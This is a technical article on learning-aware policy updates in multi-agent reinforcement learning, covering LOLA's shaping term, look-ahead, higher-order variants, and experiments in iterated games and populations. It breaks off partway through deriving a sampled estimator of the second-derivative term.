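# Learning-aware policy updates in multi-agent reinforcement learning, from LOLA to LIIR

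## What goes wrong when several agents learn at the same time?

Learning-aware policy updates are training rules for multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several programs (agents) learn by trial and error in a shared environment. An ordinary rule improves an agent's behaviour against the world as it is. A learning-aware rule also considers how the agent could benefit from changing an upcoming learning step, either its own or another agent's. The best-known example is LOLA, from *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017) by Foerster, Chen and colleagues, in which an agent calculates how its policy affects another agent's next update. A separate line of work on learned rewards led to *LIIR* (2019) by Du, Han and colleagues, which instead calculates how a learned reward affects each agent's own update.

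### The game and the learners

The usual setting is a stochastic game, or Markov game. It consists of a set of agents, a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a rule that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function $r^i$ for each agent $i$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. At every step, all agents act simultaneously, and their joint action determines each agent's reward and the probabilities of the next state.

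Agent $i$ picks its actions from a policy $\pi^i(a^i \mid s)$, a probability distribution over actions in state $s$. The policy depends on a vector of numbers $\theta^i$, the policy parameters. These may be the weights of a neural network or, in a tiny game, a handful of probabilities. (Where agents see only part of the state, the policy takes the history of observations as its input.) The agent's objective is its expected discounted return, which Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, write in the standard way:

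$$J^i(\theta^1,\dots,\theta^n)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r^i_t\Big].$$

Everybody's parameters appear inside the brackets on the left, although agent $i$ controls only $\theta^i$. Most of the trouble in this field starts there.

Agents rarely know $J^i$ as a formula, so they estimate its slope from play. The policy gradient is

$$\nabla_{\theta^i}J^i=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\,\nabla_{\theta^i}\log\pi^i(a^i_t\mid s_t)\,\big(R^i_t-b(s_t)\big)\Big],$$

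where $R^i_t$ is the discounted reward from step $t$ onward and $b(s_t)$ is a baseline, a reference level for that state. A step along this gradient makes an action more likely if a better-than-reference return followed it, and less likely otherwise. Because the baseline does not depend on the action, subtracting it leaves the average gradient unchanged and cuts the noise.

Sampled returns are still noisy, and actor-critic methods replace them with a learned estimate. The actor is the policy. The critic is a second learned function, $\hat V(s)$, which predicts the return from state $s$. Together they give an estimate of the advantage, $A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$, where $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return after action $a$ in state $s$ and $V(s)$ is the policy's average there. The simplest version uses a single step of experience:

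$$\hat A = r+\gamma \hat V(s')-\hat V(s),\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha\,\gamma^t\hat A\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(a\mid s),$$

with $s'$ the next state and $\alpha$ the step size.

In a team game, all agents receive one shared reward. In a general-sum game, each agent has its own reward function, and these may agree, conflict, or do some of both. Under centralised training with decentralised execution, the learning algorithm may use information that no single agent will have later, such as the other agents' policies or the full state, but each agent then acts only on its own observations. Amato (2024), in *A First Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describes this as the most common approach. It suits teams well but rivals badly, because parties that must develop their agents separately cannot pool information in training, as Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues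 (2024) point out in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*.

### A surface that moves underfoot

The simplest way to train several agents is to let each behave as if it were alone. A naive learner follows the gradient of its own return and treats the other policies as fixed:

$$\theta^i_{k+1}=\theta^i_k+\alpha\,\nabla_{\theta^i}J^i(\theta^1_k,\dots,\theta^n_k),$$

where $k$ counts updates. One can picture agent $i$'s return as the height of a landscape over its own parameters, with the learner walking uphill. The other agents' parameters set the shape of that landscape, and those agents are walking too. Writing $-i$ for everyone except $i$, Lin and colleagues put the result in one line:

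$$J^i(\pi^i,\pi^{-i}_k)\neq J^i(\pi^i,\pi^{-i}_{k+1}).$$

When other agents are learning, agent $i$'s return can change even if its own policy stays the same. This is called non-stationarity, and *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) also calls it the "moving target problem". Convergence proofs for single-agent learning assume that the same action in the same state always leads to the same distribution of outcomes. That assumption fails once the other agents learn, and *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) warns that agents can enter an endless cycle of adapting to one another.

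Matching pennies produces such a cycle. Two agents each show heads or tails; agent 1 wins a point from agent 2 if the coins match and loses one if they differ. The only Nash equilibrium (a set of policies from which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone) has both agents playing heads half the time. Let $u$ and $v$ be the amounts by which agent 1's and agent 2's probabilities of heads exceed one half. Then $J^1=4uv$ and $J^2=-4uv$, so one round of naive updates moves the pair by $(4\alpha v,\,-4\alpha u)$. This step is perpendicular to $(u,v)$, so the agents circle the equilibrium, and each update multiplies their squared distance from it by $1+16\alpha^2$. They drift outward until a probability hits 0 or 1. Foerster and colleagues saw something similar in the repeated version of the game. In 50 training runs with exact gradients, their naive learners ended up with nearly deterministic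 strategies, which an opponent can easily exploit, and never settled at the equilibrium.

In general, this problem is less severe than the algebra suggests. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), an overview of the theory, finds that independent learners can fail to converge outside some special cases, yet often perform satisfactorily in practice. Amato gives a more encouraging result for team games, where independent policy-gradient learners reach a local optimum under mild assumptions, though that optimum may be poor and learning may be slow. Self-interested agents can also converge to an outcome that all of them would prefer to avoid.

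### Teams that miscoordinate

Simultaneous learning can go wrong even when agents share a reward and have no conflict of interest. Suppose two agents each choose a number, and the team's reward is $-(x_1+x_2-1)^2$, so the numbers should add up to 1. Both start at 0. Each agent's gradient is 2, and with a step size of ½ each moves to 1. Because each agent corrects the whole of their shared error, together they overshoot, giving a sum of 2 and a reward as bad as the initial one. The next update returns both to 0, and the cycle repeats forever.

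Halving the step size fixes this example, which helps to explain why naive learning in teams often works. But smaller steps slow learning, and each agent still updates in response to policies that change in the same round. *K-Level Policy Gradients for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Reddi, Tiboni and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this problem with two agents, represented as points in a plane, that are trying to meet. Each agent chooses the angle of its next move, and the reward is highest when each heads for the other's future position. The best plan is to walk straight towards each other, but after a naive update, each agent heads for the place where the other was going under its old policy.

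Teams face a related difficulty when several plans are equally good. Suppose two agents earn a reward if both go left or both go right, and nothing if they split. Each agent's own value estimates may rate left and right the same. Amato explains that the agent then can't use those estimates to pick the action that matches its partner's. Better forecasts of a partner's next update directly address the stale-plan problem, but they help with ties only if they lead both agents to choose the same side.

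### Self-interested agents that harm each other

The standard example of mutual harm is the prisoner's dilemma. Two agents each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D). Foerster and colleagues use these payoffs, with agent 1's listed first:

| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Agent 1 defects** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

Whatever the other agent does, defecting pays exactly one point more than cooperating. In a single round, mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, although both agents would do better at −1 each. (Meulemans and colleagues add 2 to every payoff, so that mutual defection gives 0 and mutual cooperation 1. The game is otherwise the same, but the scores need converting before anyone compares them.)

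In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the agents play repeated rounds, and each can respond to what the other did. A memory-one policy depends only on the previous round. It consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round (CC, CD, DC and DD). With so few parameters, $J^1$ and $J^2$ have exact formulas, which makes the game convenient to study.

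Tit-for-tat is a memory-one policy that cooperates first and then copies the other agent's last move. Two tit-for-tat players earn −1 per round, while two players who always defect earn −2. Both pairings are Nash equilibria of the infinitely repeated game, and there are infinitely many others. Knowing that a learning rule converges to an equilibrium is therefore of little use without knowing which one.

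Naive learners usually reach a bad outcome. In the 50 runs by Foerster and colleagues, pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98 per round, very close to the score for permanent mutual defection. These agents used exact gradients, so gradient noise was not the cause.

The payoffs themselves go a long way towards explaining it. An act of cooperation costs an agent 1 point whatever the other does, and the other's cooperation is worth 2. Suppose the other agent responds only to one's last move, cooperating with probability $p_C$ after cooperation and $p_D$ after defection. Cooperating now costs 1 and brings in $2\gamma(p_C-p_D)$ next round. It therefore pays only if

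$$p_C-p_D>\frac{1}{2\gamma},$$

which is about 0.52 at the discount factor of 0.96 that Foerster and colleagues used. Tit-for-tat, with a gap of 1, clears this bar easily, and a naive learner that faces a fixed tit-for-tat player has every reason to cooperate. But an untrained policy that cooperates about half the time, whatever has just happened, has a gap near zero. Against such a partner the gradient lowers all five cooperation probabilities. The partner is in the same position and lowers its own. Once both agents' probabilities have fallen below 0.52, no gap between them can be large enough to make cooperation pay, and the way back is closed.

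The naive gradient leaves out the effect of one agent's policy on the other's learning. If agent 1 rewards cooperation and punishes defection strongly enough, agent 2's next gradient step will point towards cooperation, and agent 1 will get a higher return. Agent 1's gradient omits this gain because it measures agent 1's return at agent 2's current parameters. Foerster and colleagues call it a well-known shortcoming of independent learning that each agent treats the other as a static part of the environment. Meulemans and colleagues add that an agent's actions alter the experience from which the others learn. An agent therefore partly causes the non-stationarity it faces, and could influence it deliberately.

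### The chain rule through an update

The remedy that learning-aware methods share is to stop treating the updated parameters as a given and write them as a function of something the learner controls. Call that something $x$, and let $\theta$ be the parameters that a learning step is about to change. The step itself, the inner update, is

$$\theta'(x)=\theta+\alpha\,g(\theta,x),$$

where $g$ is the gradient that the step follows. The learner then judges $x$ by an outer objective $F(x,\theta')$, a return measured after the step. The chain rule gives

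$$\frac{dF}{dx}=\frac{\partial F}{\partial x}+\Big(\frac{\partial \theta'}{\partial x}\Big)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial F}{\partial \theta'},\qquad \frac{\partial \theta'}{\partial x}=\alpha\,\frac{\partial g}{\partial x}.$$

The first term is the direct effect of $x$ on the outcome. The second is the effect of $x$ on the learning step multiplied by the effect of the resulting parameters on the outcome. The sum is a meta-gradient, the gradient of an outer objective taken through an inner update. Since $g$ is already a gradient with respect to $\theta$, its derivative with respect to $x$ is a mixed second derivative, and much of the technical difficulty in this field comes from estimating it.

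LOLA and LIIR use the same calculus, but only LOLA has an agent account for another agent's learning. In LOLA, $x$ is the agent's own policy and $\theta'$ is another agent's policy. In LIIR, $x$ is a learned reward and $\theta'$ is the policy of the agent that trains on that reward.

The formula does not guarantee good results. In the example of two agents whose numbers should sum to 1, suppose agent 1 correctly models agent 2 as a naive learner with a step size of ½. It predicts that agent 2 will move from 0 to 1 and remove the entire error. Both terms of the meta-gradient are then zero, so agent 1 stays where it is and the team lands exactly on target. But if both agents model each other as naive learners, each predicts that the other will remove the error, and neither moves. A learning-aware update depends on a prediction of another agent's learning step, and that prediction can be wrong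 because the other agent is learning-aware too.

Much of the literature calls these constructions "bilevel", meaning that one optimisation problem sits inside another, but the two levels differ between papers. In *Bilevel Policy Optimization with Nyström Hypergradients* (Prakash, He and colleagues, 2026), they are the actor and the critic. The actor maximises a return estimated by the critic, and the critic fits its predictions to the actor's current policy, so ordinary actor-critic learning already has two levels even without a learned reward. The paper gives the same two-term chain rule for the case where the inner problem is solved fully, whereas the update above takes a single step. In *Learning Intrinsic Rewards as a Bi-Level Optimization Problem*, the levels are a policy and the reward function that trains it. The term "extra-level actor-critic" is less ambiguous because it means an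 actor and a critic plus one more set of learned parameters, which the method trains by differentiating through the actor's update.

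## How does an agent take a gradient through another agent's learning step?

In LOLA, the inner update is the step that another agent is about to take. The derivation below uses two agents. With more agents, the extra terms are summed over all the opponents. As in the LOLA papers, $V^i(\theta^1,\theta^2)$ denotes the expected return $J^i$.

### From an objective to an update rule

A naive agent 1 climbs $V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2)$, its return against agent 2's current parameters. A LOLA agent climbs its return after agent 2 has taken one more step:

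$$V^1(\theta^1,\;\theta^2+\Delta\theta^2).$$

Here $\Delta\theta^2$ is agent 2's anticipated learning step. Foerster and colleagues assume that agent 2 is a naive learner with step size $\eta$, so that

$$\Delta\theta^2=\eta\,\nabla_2V^2(\theta^1,\theta^2),$$

where $\nabla_2$ means the gradient with respect to $\theta^2$. The important thing is that $\theta^1$ appears on the right. Agent 2 works out its gradient against agent 1's policy, so a different policy for agent 1 would send agent 2 in a different direction.

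If the step is small, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

$$V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2+\Delta\theta^2)\;\approx\;V^1+(\Delta\theta^2)^{\top}\nabla_2V^1\;=\;V^1+\eta\,(\nabla_2V^2)^{\top}\nabla_2V^1.$$

The added term is the dot product of two gradients, both taken with respect to agent 2's parameters. The first gives the direction that most increases agent 2's return, and the second gives the direction that most increases agent 1's return. The more closely they align, the more agent 2's learning step helps agent 1, so a LOLA agent looks for policies that align them.

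Differentiating with respect to $\theta^1$ now takes the product rule, and three terms come out:

$$\underbrace{\nabla_1V^1}_{\text{naive}}\;+\;\underbrace{\eta\,(\nabla_1\nabla_2V^1)\,\nabla_2V^2}_{\text{look-ahead}}\;+\;\underbrace{\eta\,(\nabla_1\nabla_2V^2)\,\nabla_2V^1}_{\text{shaping}}.$$

Each $\nabla_1\nabla_2V$ is a matrix of mixed second derivatives, with a row for each parameter of agent 1 and a column for each parameter of agent 2. The look-ahead term corrects agent 1's gradient to account for agent 2's parameters after its step. The shaping term multiplies the effect of agent 1's parameters on agent 2's step by the value of that step to agent 1. *Learning to model other minds* (2017), OpenAI's announcement of the method, uses two agents, Alice and Bob, to explain the shaping term as a measure of how Alice can change Bob's learning step to increase her own rewards.

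The original LOLA leaves out the look-ahead term. With $\delta$ as agent 1's own step size, its rule is

$$\theta^1\leftarrow\theta^1+\delta\,\nabla_1V^1+\delta\eta\,(\nabla_1\nabla_2V^2)\,\nabla_2V^1.$$

Foerster and colleagues treat $\nabla_2V^1$ as a constant when they differentiate the dot product, because LOLA is meant to shape the direction of the opponent's learning. This drops a term, whose effect they left to future work. Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, restore the term because their convergence analysis depends on it. Another version skips the Taylor expansion and differentiates $V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2+\Delta\theta^2)$ directly. Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022), in *COLA*, call this exact LOLA, as opposed to Taylor LOLA.

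Three slightly different updates therefore share a name, but this usually does no harm. Willi and colleagues compared exact LOLA with the three-term Taylor version on a range of small games and found that the two learned different behaviour only in Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and both suffer a catastrophic loss if neither swerves. When the agents assumed large learning steps, those using the Taylor version crashed and those using the exact version swerved. This is roughly where one would expect a first-order expansion to fail, since it is accurate only for small steps.

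In all three versions, agent 1 has to know agent 2's parameters, reward function, learning rule and step size. In a small matrix game, it can then calculate every term exactly. In larger games, it has to estimate the terms from sampled play, often using a fitted model of agent 2 in place of its true parameters, and these estimates introduce further problems.

### Predicting a step without differentiating through it

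The idea of responding to an opponent's next policy is older than LOLA. Zhang and Lesser (2010), in *Multi-Agent Learning with Policy Prediction*, proposed that each agent forecast the other's next strategy and take its own gradient there:

$$\theta^1\leftarrow\theta^1+\delta\,\nabla_1V^1(\theta^1,\;\theta^2+\Delta\theta^2),\qquad \Delta\theta^2\ \text{held constant.}$$

This is look-ahead. Expanding it gives the naive and look-ahead terms but no shaping term. In code, look-ahead is exact LOLA with a single stop-gradient operation around $\Delta\theta^2$, which makes the software treat the opponent's predicted update as a constant. The difference in behaviour is larger, because a look-ahead agent only prepares for the opponent's next policy, while a LOLA agent also considers how to change it.

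Look-ahead is good at stopping agents from cycling around an equilibrium. In matching pennies, $V^1=4uv$ and $V^2=-4uv$, where $u$ and $v$ are the agents' deviations from the equilibrium. Agent 1 forecasts that $v$ will become $v-4\eta u$, so its gradient is $4v-16\eta u$ instead of $4v$. Agent 2's becomes $-4u-16\eta v$. The new terms pull both agents towards the equilibrium. With $\delta=\eta=0.1$, each round of updates multiplies their squared distance from it by about 0.87, whereas naive updates with the same step size multiply it by 1.16.

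Zhang and Lesser proved that, in two-player, two-action games and in the limit of tiny steps, the agents' strategies converge to a Nash equilibrium if both use a sufficiently short forecast, or if one does and the other is naive. The forecast has to be short because a long one can reverse the sign of an agent's gradient, and the pair may then settle somewhere that isn't an equilibrium. The earlier result for naive gradient ascent was weaker, showing that average payoffs converge to those of an equilibrium but that the strategies may keep cycling.

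In a two-agent zero-sum game, look-ahead and the original LOLA are identical to first order, because substituting $V^2=-V^1$ into the shaping term introduces two minus signs, which cancel and leave the look-ahead term. Testing whether an agent gains anything by differentiating through its opponent's step therefore requires a game that is not zero-sum, which rules out matching pennies.

### An example in two numbers

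The smallest useful example has one parameter per agent. Agent 1 controls $x$, agent 2 controls $y$, and their returns are

$$V^1=y-\tfrac12x^2,\qquad V^2=xy-\tfrac12y^2.$$

Agent 1's reward increases with $y$ and decreases as $x$ moves away from zero. Agent 2's reward is highest when $y$ equals $x$. Agent 2 is naive, so it follows its own gradient, $x-y$, which moves $y$ towards the current value of $x$.

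A naive agent 1 has the gradient $-x$, which doesn't depend on $y$, so $x$ goes to 0 and $y$ follows. Look-ahead doesn't help, because evaluating agent 1's gradient at the predicted $y$ doesn't change it. In the formula, the look-ahead term vanishes because $\partial^2V^1/\partial x\,\partial y=0$.

A LOLA agent substitutes the predicted step before it differentiates:

$$V^1\big(x,\;y+\eta(x-y)\big)=y+\eta(x-y)-\tfrac12x^2,\qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial x}=\eta-x.$$

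The extra $\eta$ is the shaping term, the product of $\partial V^1/\partial y=1$, $\partial^2V^2/\partial x\,\partial y=1$ and the step size. With $\eta=0.1$, agent 1 converges to $x=0.1$ and agent 2 to the same value.

| Agent 1's rule | Gradient for $x$ | Final $x$ and $y$ | $V^1$ | $V^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | $-x$ | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Look-ahead | $-x$ | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LOLA, $\eta=0.1$ | $0.1-x$ | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.005 |

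Agent 1 loses 0.005 through $x$ and gains 0.1 through $y$. Agent 2 also gains a little, although agent 1 gives no weight to agent 2's return.

At the final point, agent 2 has stopped moving, so its anticipated step is zero, but the shaping term is still 0.1. The shaping term depends on how agent 2's step would change if $x$ changed, and that sensitivity need not be zero when the step is. Look-ahead terms are proportional to the step, so they vanish with it. Because the shaping term remains, a LOLA agent can rest at a point where its own naive gradient is not zero (here it is $-0.1$), and it can also leave stable fixed points where it would have done better to stay.

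The example also shows how much LOLA misses by anticipating only one step. Agent 2 will eventually copy any $x$, so agent 1's best choice is $x=1$, which would give both agents 0.5. With $\eta=0.1$, LOLA accounts for only a tenth of that response. Anticipating more of agent 2's steps would capture more of it, but would also have drawbacks.

### Where reciprocity comes from

In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaping term explains why LOLA needs repeated play. Let $p$ and $q$ be the two agents' probabilities of cooperating in a single round. With the usual payoffs, the returns simplify to

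$$V^1=-2-p+2q,\qquad V^2=-2-q+2p.$$

Neither formula contains a product of $p$ and $q$, so all the mixed second derivatives are zero. Agent 2 loses 1 by cooperating, whatever agent 1 does. In the one-shot game, LOLA and look-ahead are therefore identical to naive learning, and both agents defect.

Repetition gives agent 1 a handle on agent 2's gradient. Suppose agent 1 cooperates with probability $p_C$ after agent 2 has cooperated and $p_D$ after agent 2 has defected. Agent 2, to keep the algebra short, cooperates with the same probability $q$ in every round. Using discounted returns per round, agent 2's gradient is

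$$\frac{\partial V^2}{\partial q}=-1+2\gamma\,(p_C-p_D),$$

which turns positive at the threshold of about 0.52 for $p_C-p_D$ that a naive learner also faces when it decides whether cooperation pays. The mixed second derivatives are now $2\gamma$ for $p_C$ and $-2\gamma$ for $p_D$. Agent 1 gains $2-\gamma(p_C-p_D)$ per unit of $q$, which is always positive. The shaping term therefore pushes $p_C$ up and $p_D$ down by equal amounts, and those are the changes that turn an indiscriminate policy into tit-for-tat.

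The naive term still opposes half of this. If all three probabilities start at one half, the naive gradient on $p_C$ is $-\gamma/2$ and the shaping term is $+4\gamma\eta$. Their sum is positive only if $\eta$ exceeds 1/8. An agent that expects its opponent to learn very slowly will see little return on rewarding cooperation and will learn to defect like a naive one. Willi and colleagues found the same pattern in the full iterated game: with an assumed step size of 0.03, all the algorithms that they compared ended in mutual defection. (Their agents adjust log-odds and not probabilities, so 1/8 is not a number to look for in their results.)

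### What happened with exact gradients

Foerster and colleagues first tested LOLA on the iterated prisoner's dilemma and iterated matching pennies, with memory-one policies and exact first and second derivatives. Over 50 training runs each, they compared pairs of naive learners with pairs of LOLA agents:

| Exact gradients, 50 runs | Naive pair | LOLA pair |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: tit-for-tat play | 20.8% | 81.0% |
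| Prisoner's dilemma: return per round | −1.98 | −1.06 |
| Matching pennies: Nash play | 0.0% | 98.8% |
| Matching pennies: standard deviation of return | 0.37 | 0.02 |

The returns are the clearest evidence, because LOLA raised them nearly all the way from −2 (mutual defection) to −1 (mutual cooperation). The tit-for-tat percentages are harder to interpret. They can't be simple shares of the 50 runs, since 20.8% of 50 isn't a whole number. And if a fifth of the naive pairs had cooperated throughout, naive pairs would have averaged about −1.8.

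The researchers had not written tit-for-tat into the algorithm. Its appearance surprised them, according to *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of unexpected results in machine learning. Later experiments have reproduced the basic result.

Letcher and colleagues compared naive learners, look-ahead agents and three-term LOLA agents in the same game, using exact gradients and averaging the results over 300 runs. LOLA agents mostly played tit-for-tat, while look-ahead agents and naive learners mostly defected. Since the original LOLA reached tit-for-tat without the look-ahead term, the two experiments together make a good case that the shaping term is responsible for tit-for-tat in this game. The matching pennies result supports a weaker conclusion, because the original LOLA and look-ahead coincide to first order in that game.

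A more serious limitation is that gradients depend on how the policy is parameterized, so two parameterizations of the same policy can lead to different updates. For ordinary gradient ascent on a single objective, this mostly affects the speed of learning, but for LOLA it can change which equilibrium the agents reach. Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, using a version of the prisoner's dilemma with an adjustable benefit of cooperating. They counted a run as finding tit-for-tat if the agents earned more than 80% of the best joint reward and both cooperated with probability below 0.65 after the other had defected.

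With the usual table of five log-odds, and after tuning, LOLA met this standard in all 20 runs whenever the game was a real dilemma. Zhao and colleagues then changed the coordinates so that one parameter of each agent moved all five log-odds at once, raising one and lowering the other four by twice as much. Every earlier policy was still available, but LOLA failed in every run. Neural network policies also caused problems, particularly when the reward for cooperation was only slightly higher than for defection. The 2017 result is therefore solid for the parameters that Foerster and colleagues used, but it is limited evidence about other ways of representing the same behaviour.

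Foerster and colleagues also entered exact-gradient LOLA in a round-robin tournament against four older learning algorithms. Two were forms of Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action and favours the best. One tracked only its own actions, and the other joint actions. The other two algorithms were policy hill-climbing, which shifts probability towards the action that currently looks best, and WoLF ("Win or Learn Fast"), a variant that learns faster when it is losing. Each pair played 1,000 episodes of 200 rounds.

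LOLA had the highest average return in the prisoner's dilemma, which is encouraging because these opponents do not take the exact gradient steps that LOLA predicts. In matching pennies, it finished near the middle, which is about what one should expect from an agent that plays the equilibrium. Playing heads half the time earns an average of zero against any opponent, so the agent can't exploit others or be exploited.

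### When the opponent is not naive

When two LOLA agents play each other, each wrongly predicts that the other will take a naive learning step. The obvious fix is to predict a LOLA step instead. Foerster and colleagues call this second-order LOLA, which treats the opponent as a first-order LOLA agent, while first-order LOLA treats the opponent as naive. Since the LOLA step already contains second derivatives, differentiating through it requires third derivatives, which are manageable with exact formulas but very noisy when estimated from samples.

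Willi and colleagues write the whole ladder as a recursion. If $h_i^n$ is agent $i$'s update at order $n$, and both agents use the same step size $\alpha$, then

$$h_1^{n+1}=\alpha\,\nabla_1\big[V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2+h_2^n)\big],\qquad h_2^{n+1}=\alpha\,\nabla_2\big[V^2(\theta^1+h_1^n,\theta^2)\big],$$

starting from the assumption that the other agent doesn't move at all. Order 0 is then naive learning and order 1 is exact LOLA. If the updates settle down as $n$ grows, the limit is consistent (given some smoothness conditions), meaning that each agent's update correctly takes account of the update that the other actually makes.

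Successive orders of LOLA don't always converge. In the earlier team game, where two numbers should add up to 1, naive agents with a step size of ½ overshoot and first-order LOLA agents stay put. Each second-order agent models the other as staying put, so together they overshoot again. Third-order agents stay put, and the alternation continues at every higher order. With a smaller step size of $\alpha=0.1$, the orders do converge. The fraction of the error that each agent corrects is 0.2 at order 0, then 0.128, 0.152 and 0.144, approaching about 0.146.

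Willi and colleagues found the same pattern when they measured how far the agents' updates were from being consistent in another two-parameter game. At a step size of 0.1, the mismatch shrank from 0.08 for ordinary LOLA to 0.000002 at sixth order. At a step size of 1, it grew from 128 to 131,072. Higher orders also diverged in the iterated prisoner's dilemma at a step size of 1. This is a problem because reciprocity requires a fairly large anticipated step, while the recursion requires a small one.

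Foerster and colleagues asked a more practical question: would a self-interested agent want to climb this ladder? They paired learners of different orders in the prisoner's dilemma with exact gradients and a step size of 0.5. The row agent's return per round comes first:

| | Naive | LOLA | Second-order LOLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Naive** | −1.99, −1.99 | −1.54, −1.28 | −1.46, −1.46 |
| **LOLA** | −1.28, −1.54 | −1.04, −1.04 | −1.14, −1.17 |

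Against a naive opponent, switching from naive learning to LOLA raises an agent's return from −1.99 to −1.28. Against a LOLA opponent, the same switch raises it from −1.54 to −1.04. LOLA therefore does better than naive learning against either opponent. Second-order LOLA does worse than plain LOLA in both cases, getting −1.17 instead of −1.04 against a LOLA opponent and −1.46 instead of −1.28 against a naive one. The lower return against a naive opponent makes sense, since the second-order agent predicts a LOLA step that the opponent doesn't take.

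Foerster and colleagues took this as a sign that two LOLA agents may be in equilibrium, with no arms race towards ever higher orders, though they did not claim to have proved it. The evidence is thin, since it comes from one game and one step size and includes no result for two second-order agents.

The LOLA agent scores −1.28 to the naive learner's −1.54, a lead of 0.26, but it would be fairer to call this partly successful teaching that leaves the teacher ahead than exploitation. The naive learner does 0.45 per round better than it would against another naive learner. The LOLA agent also does worse than it would against a copy of itself, whereas an exploiter should do better against a naive opponent than against an equal.

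An agent can exploit naive learners much more harshly than LOLA does. In *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022), Lu, Willi and colleagues trained an agent called M-FOS to choose a whole sequence of policies while its opponent learned over 100 updates. Against naive learners, M-FOS earned −0.51 per round and the learners earned −2.14, which is worse than the −2 of permanent mutual defection. In the same comparison, LOLA earned −1.30 and the naive learners earned −1.52. M-FOS had found a form of extortion, in which the opponent's best response is to cooperate even though the extortioner takes most of the benefit. M-FOS also learned to exploit LOLA, so an opponent that plans further ahead can beat LOLA agents even though adding one more level of gradient, as second-order LOLA does, didn't help.

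### Populations of strangers

In all these experiments, the same two agents meet repeatedly. Bouteiller, Soma and Beltrame (2024), in *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning*, tried LOLA in populations of 200,000 agents, paired anew at random at every step. Each pair plays one round of a simple game, and each agent then updates its policy using all three terms of the LOLA gradient. Agents don't remember past rounds, so they can't play tit-for-tat. An agent that shapes its partner's learning is also unlikely to meet that partner again, and can benefit only to the extent that its partners resemble the rest of the population.

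In Stag Hunt, two hunters who both go for the stag receive $s>1$ each, a hunter who goes for a hare receives 1 regardless of what the other does, and one who hunts the stag alone gets nothing. Populations of naive learners ended up hunting hares. Populations of LOLA agents all ended up hunting stags, the better equilibrium, if $s$ was large enough. When a mixed population contained enough LOLA agents, its naive learners also ended up hunting stags.

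In the stag hunt, let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities that agents 1 and 2 hunt the stag. Their values are $V^1=spq+1-p$ and $V^2=spq+1-q$. Agent 1 benefits if agent 2 hunts the stag, and a higher $p$ makes the stag more attractive to agent 2, so the shaping term, $\eta s^2p$, is never negative. If two identical agents adjust these probabilities directly and $s=1.5$, naive learners move towards the stag only if they start with a probability above 0.67. With $\eta=0.5$, three-term LOLA lowers that threshold to 0.47.

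In Hawk-Dove, the same mechanism hurts both agents. Two doves share food and get 1 each, a hawk facing a dove gets 2 and the dove gets 0, and two hawks injure each other and each get a negative payoff $f$. Each agent earns more when the other plays dove, and playing hawk makes dove more attractive to the other. The shaping term therefore pushes both agents towards hawk, since each assumes the other will respond by moving towards dove. A LOLA agent trained against a copy of itself played hawk 70% of the time, which isn't an equilibrium and earns both sides less than the mixed equilibrium that naive learning finds.

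The populations behaved better than this pair would suggest. Both naive and LOLA populations separated into near-permanent hawks and near-permanent doves, and each population's average policy was at the mixed Nash equilibrium. LOLA delays cooperation here in the sense that its populations took longer to reach a stable balance, although individual agents committed to one role sooner. When Bouteiller and colleagues mixed the two kinds of learner to see whether the LOLA agents would take the hawks' share, each kind made up half of the hawks and half of the doves.

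Rock-Paper-Scissors is zero-sum, so look-ahead and shaping again both move policies towards the equilibrium. LOLA populations quickly converged on playing each action a third of the time. Naive populations split into three groups that always played rock, paper or scissors, with a few agents at a time moving to whichever group beat the largest one. Bouteiller and colleagues describe this difference as a loss of diversity under LOLA. They also warn that average policies end up near an equilibrium partly because agents are paired at random, even when a fixed pair would not end up there. If the same agents in Hawk-Dove had kept their partners, each pair would have settled into one hawk and one dove.

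## How is that gradient estimated from sampled play, and how accurate is it?

Outside small matrix games, a LOLA agent has to estimate its gradient from episodes of play. The naive part of the gradient is an ordinary policy gradient, but the shaping term is harder to estimate because it contains a matrix of mixed second derivatives, $\nabla_1\nabla_2V^2$.

### A return times two scores

Let $\xi$ be an episode, with its states and both agents' actions. Its probability $P(\xi)$ is the product of the environment's probabilities for the states and each agent's probabilities for its own actions. If $R^2(\xi)$ is agent 2's discounted return in that episode, then $V^2=\sum_\xi P(\xi)R^2(\xi)$.

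The derivation uses the identity $\nabla P=P\,\nabla\log P$. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and only agent 2's action probabilities depend on $\theta^2$, so

$$\nabla_2P(\xi)=P(\xi)\,S^2(\xi),\qquad S^2(\xi)=\sum_t\nabla_2\log\pi^2(a^2_t\mid s_t).$$

$S^2$ is agent 2's score function, the direction in parameter space that would make its actions in this episode more likely. The agents choose their actions independently, so $S^2$ does not depend on $\theta^1$. Differentiating again, this time with respect to $\theta^1$, therefore only brings in agent 1's score:

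$$\nabla_1\nabla_2V^2=\mathbb{E}\big[R^2(\xi)\,S^1(\xi)\,S^2(\xi)^{\top}\big].$$

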